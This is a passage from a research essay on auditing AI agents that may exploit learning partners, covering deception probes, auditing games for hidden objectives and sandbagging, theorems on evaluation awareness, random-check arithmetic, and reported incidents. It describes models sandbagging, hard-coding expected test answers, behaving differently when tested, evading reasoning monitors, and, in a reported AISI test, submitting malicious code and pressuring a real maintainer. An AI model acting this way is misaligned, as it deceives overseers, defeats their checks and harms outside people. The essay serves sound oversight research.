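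This comparison is open to the same objection as the early probes. The honest versions had different instructions, and instructions to mislead a committee could make such words appear in the activations whether or not the agent decided to comply. Molinari and Bettineschi also chose the words from those unusually common in the colluders' own activations, which probably exaggerates the difference. A fairer test would include agents that refused the same instructions and would draw the word list from separate runs.

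One detection method needs no labeled examples and looks for a pair of agents that share words more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group. Its average score was 0.92 in the committee scenarios, compared with 0.99 for the trained probes, but it fell to chance in scenarios where agents had different jobs. Colluding pairs also share private instructions and messages, which may explain part of what the method detects.

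The blackjack experiment is more convincing. The player receiving the signals had to judge whether the hidden card count was negative, neutral or "hot", meaning favorable. Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the strengths of "Negative" and "HOT" in that player's activations everywhere except at the position that produces the answer. The player then judged 57% of negative hands to be hot, up from 2%. Swapping the strengths of random pairs of words left the share at 2% or less.

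The instructions stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain this effect. The result is good evidence that the player used an internal representation of the count, at least in this one model. It doesn't show that the player expected anyone to lose, or chose its bets for that reason. Still, an experiment on a shaper could use the same design and replace "the learner will retaliate" with "the learner will keep cooperating".

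### Searching for an unknown objective

In these studies, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden trait, and another team tries to find the trait without being told what it is.

In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, a model had learned to pursue high reward in ways its designers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four investigating teams found the objective.

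Later games were less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models and asked which were deliberately underperforming on tests. After 160 hours, the team had classified only one correctly. It had missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Deception probes were more useful than reading transcripts, but they gave false alarms on harmless habits, such as using double negatives, that the opposing team had trained into the models for this purpose. When the team could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

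Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human team with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior and trained each model not to confess. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model. It found the behavior in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58%. It did not look inside the model, but had a second AI write many varied passages for the model to continue.

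Tools that used activations helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse on average than conversation alone on models trained more strongly not to confess. One reason is that the investigator didn't always understand the evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers, one tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator still asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

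In one of the 14 behaviors, which resembles shaping, the model secretly tries to make users emotionally attached to it. The investigator reliably found this through conversation because it appeared in ordinary replies. A shaper that cooperates until it benefits from exploitation would show no such behavior in its replies before it defects.

### Labels for deception

To know whether a detector works, researchers need examples where they are confident of the right answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that they lack such examples of strategic deception, which it defines as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

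A comparable case is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened, and may have no idea what its owner believes. One test is whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly skeptical.

A shaper that learned by trial and error may have acquired a habit of cooperating early and defecting late without predicting what the learner will do. If researchers label its activations as planned exploitation, a probe trained on those labels will learn to recognize the habit. To distinguish habit from planning, they could pair the shaper with a learner that has stopped updating and always cooperates. A planner that noticed this would have no reason to wait before defecting, while a habitual shaper would still cooperate first. Even if researchers found no prediction of loss in the habitual shaper,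 it would harm a learner just as much.

Researchers could instead instruct a language model to exploit its partner, but the model might then only be role-playing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test scenario in which a secret agent has to hide a security breach from the President. The reply read like fiction, describing the model's own rigid posture and steady voice. When asked whether scenarios of this kind were plausible as real instructions, the larger and newer models they tested generally answered that most were not.

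Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept identifying itself as Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. They think this may be a changed belief rather than a lie. Similarly, a prompt meant to make a shaper misrepresent the payoffs might lead it to believe the false payoffs. The shaper could then harm the learner while expecting to help.

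A model's written reasoning can show which label is correct if it states an intention to deceive. But a detector tested only on such cases may work only when the model states its intentions. In the experiment where agents approved work they couldn't check, Rose and colleagues found a stated intention to deceive in only 2 of 229 collusive rounds.

Part of the labeling problem is easier for shaping. Researchers can run the learner forward to see how it changes, so they have correct answers for a probe that looks for the shaper's predictions of the learner's updates. They have no comparable way to check whether the shaper chose its moves because of those predictions. Mohsin and Rahman's free-choice agents come closest to solving this, because their labels record what each agent decided rather than what it was told to do, but two agents can make the same decision for different reasons.

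### What the shaper cannot know

Even a perfect reading of the shaper's internal states might not show whether the learner ended up worse off. In the 100-round game, that depended on whether the shaper had replaced a partner that always defected or one that reciprocated. If the shaper doesn't know which partner it replaced, its internal states can be identical in both cases, just as the moves are.

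The shaper might also be sincerely mistaken. Suppose it believes the earlier partner always defected and regards its own 30 defections as a fair return for improving the learner's position. An auditor who read its internal states correctly would find that it expected the learner to gain 40. If the earlier partner had reciprocated, the learner lost 60, and the auditor could not discover this from the shaper's internal states.

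Researchers who look for an expectation of loss in the shaper must also decide what counts as a loss. The shaper that defected in the last ten of 100 games left the learner better off than a naive partner would have, but worse off than tit-for-tat would have. If the shaper predicted the learner's total correctly, it predicted a gain relative to the naive partner and a loss relative to tit-for-tat. Researchers could train a probe on labels based on either baseline. They might discover which baseline the shaper uses, but they would still have to judge whether it is the right one for the learner.

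## Agents that adapt to the audit

A copied-learner test gives the right answer only if the shaper treats the copies as it treats learners in ordinary use. Suppose a shaper plays tit-for-tat with every learner an auditor supplies and exploits all the others. Each copy would earn about 1 per round, and the auditor would learn nothing about how the other learners fare.

An agent shows evaluation awareness when its behavior varies with signs that someone is testing it. The agent doesn't have to understand what a test is. For example, if an auditor uses only learners with no history, and the shaper happens to have learned to be gentler with newcomers, the shaper will look better in the test than it does elsewhere.

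### What a passed test identifies

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a theorem about what an auditor can conclude when such an agent passes. It writes the agent's policy as $\pi(a \mid h, z)$, the probability of action $a$ given the interaction so far, $h$, and any sign $z$ that tends to accompany testing. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The auditor sees the agent's behavior in only a finite set of interactions.
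2. The agent's policy can depend on $z$.
3. Among the possible explanations of the agent, there are two whose policies agree throughout the test but differ outside it.

When an agent can adapt to the audit, passing shows only that its policy complies under test-like conditions. Some such policies comply everywhere and others don't, but both kinds leave identical audit records, so no behavioral audit can separate them.

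The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, that no finite test covers every situation, so it would hold even for an agent that ignored $z$. Evaluation awareness matters because it determines where the gap in coverage falls. An auditor can normally shrink this gap by adding tests. But if the agent's policy changes when there are signs of testing, more tests with the same signs will only show how the agent behaves when those signs are present.

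Santos-Grueiro simulated this with agents crossing a bridge over lava. In the tests, the bridge always had guardrails. A careful agent and an agent that took a dangerous shortcut whenever guardrails were scarce each failed in about 0.01% of runs. In ordinary use, where the bridge had guardrails only half the time, the careful agent failed in 0.02% of runs and the other in 48%.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its prompt was marked as an evaluation and another when it was marked as ordinary use. After training with a standard method on about 1,500 examples, the model gave the intended label on every new question.

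This shows that ordinary training can easily produce such a policy. It isn't evidence that models acquire one by themselves, since the experiment taught the switch directly. The switch also failed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements. The model then gave the intended label only 16% of the time and gave no valid label in two thirds of cases. Of its 960 valid labels, 959 were the one for evaluations, so the rewording didn't reveal the model's other policy.

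### The auditor's own limits

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, looks at the same problem from the auditor's side. The theory groups possible inputs that the agent can't tell apart, and separately groups those that the auditor can't tell apart. Its main result is that passing a test can show that an agent draws every distinction the auditor draws, but can never show that it draws no others.

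Suppose a judge grades worked solutions to math problems and reads only the final answers. An agent that also reads the reasoning can reply exactly as if it had ignored it, and the judge can't tell. But an agent that misreads 8 as 3 must give the same reply to both numbers, so it fails on one of them if the judge tests both and expects different replies. Failing therefore shows that the agent can't make a distinction the test requires, at least when it is trying to pass. Passing doesn't rule out that the agent can make further distinctions that the judge doesn't test.

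Similarly, if an auditor catches a shaper treating patient and impatient learners differently, that shows the shaper can distinguish them. If the shaper treats them alike, it may be unable to tell them apart, or it may be choosing not to act on the difference. According to Mahran, anyone who concludes from behavior alone that an agent lacks an ability has to assume that the agent cooperated with the test.

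The theory has demanding assumptions. Each reply depends only on the current input, with no memory of earlier ones. The auditor must try every input to be sure that a pass can be trusted. To imitate a weaker agent, the examinee must know how that agent would behave and work out the right replies. Mahran proves that a suitable policy exists, but not that a real agent would find it or choose to use it.

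A shaper's moves depend on earlier rounds, so the theory applies to shaping only if the input is the whole history of play. Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma have more than a million possible histories. No auditor will try them all, so even the reassuring half of the result is uncertain in practice.

Mahran's account of which tests an auditor can grade applies here more easily. An auditor can grade a test only if any two cases that look the same to them also have the same acceptable replies. The two worlds of the 100-round game look the same to an auditor who has only the record, but the 30 defections are acceptable in one and not in the other. This auditor therefore can't grade a test for extraction, even if the shaper doesn't try to hide anything.

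Adding an observer helps only if it can distinguish cases that the existing observers can't. A second auditor who reads the same list of moves adds nothing, but an advertiser who reports what each purchase was worth does. Mahran also proves that if an auditor cross-checks its sources of evidence, an agent that controls one source and can't influence the others can use it to mislead the auditor only about things that all the others miss. A payoff log kept by the learner's owner is therefore likely to be more useful than a longer explanation from the shaper.

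### Sixty random checks

An auditor could get around evaluation awareness by making tests impossible to distinguish from ordinary use. An agent would then have to behave well in general in order to pass. Santos-Grueiro gives this idea an exact form. Let $V$ be the largest difference, between tests and ordinary use, in how often the agent does any particular thing. Let $I$ be the information that the agent's observations carry about which of the two it is in, measured in natural units and with both equally likely. Then

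$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

If the observations carry no information, $V$ is 0, and the agent exploits learners as often in ordinary use as in tests. If the agent sees a single cue that correctly indicates whether it is being tested 55% of the time, $I$ is about 0.005 and $V$ is at most about 0.10. An agent that exploits 3% of learners in tests could exploit at most about 13% of learners in ordinary use.

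A difference of ten percentage points is still large if exploitation is rare. Suppose that one ordinary interaction in ten obviously isn't a test, and the rest look exactly like tests. An agent that guesses as well as possible is again right only 55% of the time, but it could exploit 5% of its ordinary interactions without ever exploiting a test learner. Tests therefore have to resemble every kind of ordinary interaction, not just the typical kind.

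If they do, random checks are powerful. When a shaper exploits 5% of its interactions and an auditor checks 60 chosen at random, the chance that none of the 60 is exploitative is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046.$$

The shaper escapes about 4.6% of the time, provided the auditor spreads the checks across many learners. If the shaper always exploits one learner in twenty and never exploits the rest, 60 checks on 60 different learners give the same escape rate, but 20 checks on each of three learners would miss the exploitation 86% of the time.

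The calculation also assumes that every check that encounters extraction detects it. Let $u$ be the chance that the shaper fails to recognize a check, and $s$ the chance that a check detects extraction when it encounters it. If the shaper behaves well whenever it recognizes a check, it escapes detection in all 60 checks with probability $(1 - 0.05\,us)^{60}$.

| Checks the shaper fails to recognize | Extraction the checks recognize | Shaper's chance of escaping |
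|---|---|---|
| All | All | 4.6% |
| Half | All | 22% |
| All | Half | 22% |
| Half | Half | 47% |
| All | None | 100% |

More realistic tests raise $u$ but not $s$. For a rule about moves, such as a ban on defecting right after mutual cooperation, $s$ can be 1 and the original calculation holds. When extraction is defined by outcomes, each check lacks the counterfactual it needs. An auditor who draws the 100-round game as one of the 60 will find the 30 defections but still won't know the learner's baseline.

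Flagging every suspicious game isn't a good solution, because false flags add up too. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless interactions, a shaper that never exploits anyone has a 45% chance of being flagged at least once in 60 checks.

An auditor who can copy learners in live use could supply the missing comparison. The auditor would save a copy of each of 60 randomly chosen learners just before it met the shaper, let the interaction go ahead as usual, and run the copy with a reference partner. The shaper would meet only real learners, so it would have no test to recognize. The auditor would still have to choose the reference partner.

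### Do current models recognize tests?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, report that models couldn't reliably tell the institute's test transcripts from real deployment data. This is encouraging for designing tests that models can't recognize, although two of the models could tell evaluation from deployment when prompted. Mahran's result about abilities also applies here, because a model that does badly at spotting tests might be performing below its ability.

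Developers are finding more evaluation awareness in their newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this second finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. They may be better behaved, better at detecting simulations, or both.

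OpenAI had already warned that an absence of observed failures in the earlier model doesn't establish reliability across settings. In the same note, added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, it said readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

Written reasoning probably understates how often models suspect a test. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the task, and warns that such reasoning may stop being readable in a model's writing as training continues. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes results from tools for reading internal states, which indicated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioral testing without writing this down.

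An agent may also make the opposite mistake and take something real for part of a test. In July 2026, AISI was running cybersecurity tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and the published reasoning includes passages where the agent considers whether its environment is real. In its *Incident Report*, AISI could not determine how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

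In an analysis published in October, AISI replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought nobody was real, although it may not have believed the researchers. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. An auditor can't tell from those trends how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

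Even a perfect result is hard to interpret under these conditions. In separate tests, AISI checked whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution about these results, partly because models increasingly recognize when they are being evaluated and partly because the tests cover only some kinds of misbehavior.

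Neither OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 nor AISI's October analysis tested the shaping of learners. Their findings make it plausible that a capable shaper could notice an audit, but they don't show how often it would or whether it would then treat learners differently. Both may depend heavily on the setting. In a game where players exchange only Cs and Ds, a shaper has few clues that it is being tested beyond how the learner plays, while a negotiation in ordinary language could contain many.

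### What would leave shaping unverifiable

An auditor would have no reliable way to verify whether shaping was extractive if five conditions held together:

- The learner's payoffs are private.
- Nobody can rerun the learner.
- The shaper takes its gains after the audit ends.
- The shaper can recognize tests.
- Nobody can interpret the shaper's internal states.

When the learner is a program, its owner can remove both obstacles on the learner's side by disclosing the payoffs and saving working copies for the auditor to rerun. An advertiser that suspects a search engine of exploiting its bidding software has good reason to do this, though it might also exaggerate its losses. Disclosure helps less when the learner is a person, because people often don't know what a choice was worth to them. The auditor also can't rerun a person, so it would have to use randomized trials instead.

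Better design can reduce the problem of delayed gains. An auditor can keep making random checks for as long as the shaper operates, instead of certifying it once. A platform could also limit how long a shaper deals with the same learner, which leaves the shaper less time to benefit from an early investment. But a known end date weakens a selfish shaper's incentive to cooperate, so continued checks seem better where someone will fund them.

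An auditor can make tests harder to recognize, especially by sampling ordinary interactions instead of inventing scenarios. But the auditor can't guarantee that the tests are unrecognizable, because behavior alone can't show that the shaper is unable to find signs of a test. If the auditor can copy the learners the shaper meets in ordinary use, they can measure outcomes without that guarantee.

The mixed results from probes show that access to a shaper's internals doesn't make them interpretable, but access can still be useful. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to the weights of language models. Noise significantly raised the scores of models instructed to underperform in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because it disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the models' ability. Similar noise might expose a shaper that behaves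 well only in tests, although a shaper that began to defect under noise might have lost its ability to cooperate. Reading a shaper's purpose directly will require both access and better interpretability research.

All five conditions could hold for a capable assistant that advises one person for several years. Some of the person's gains and losses are hidden even from them, nobody can replay those years with a different assistant, and the advice that harms them most may come long after any audit. The developer could allow continued random checks and give auditors access to the assistant's internals, but auditors still couldn't learn how that person would have fared with other advice.
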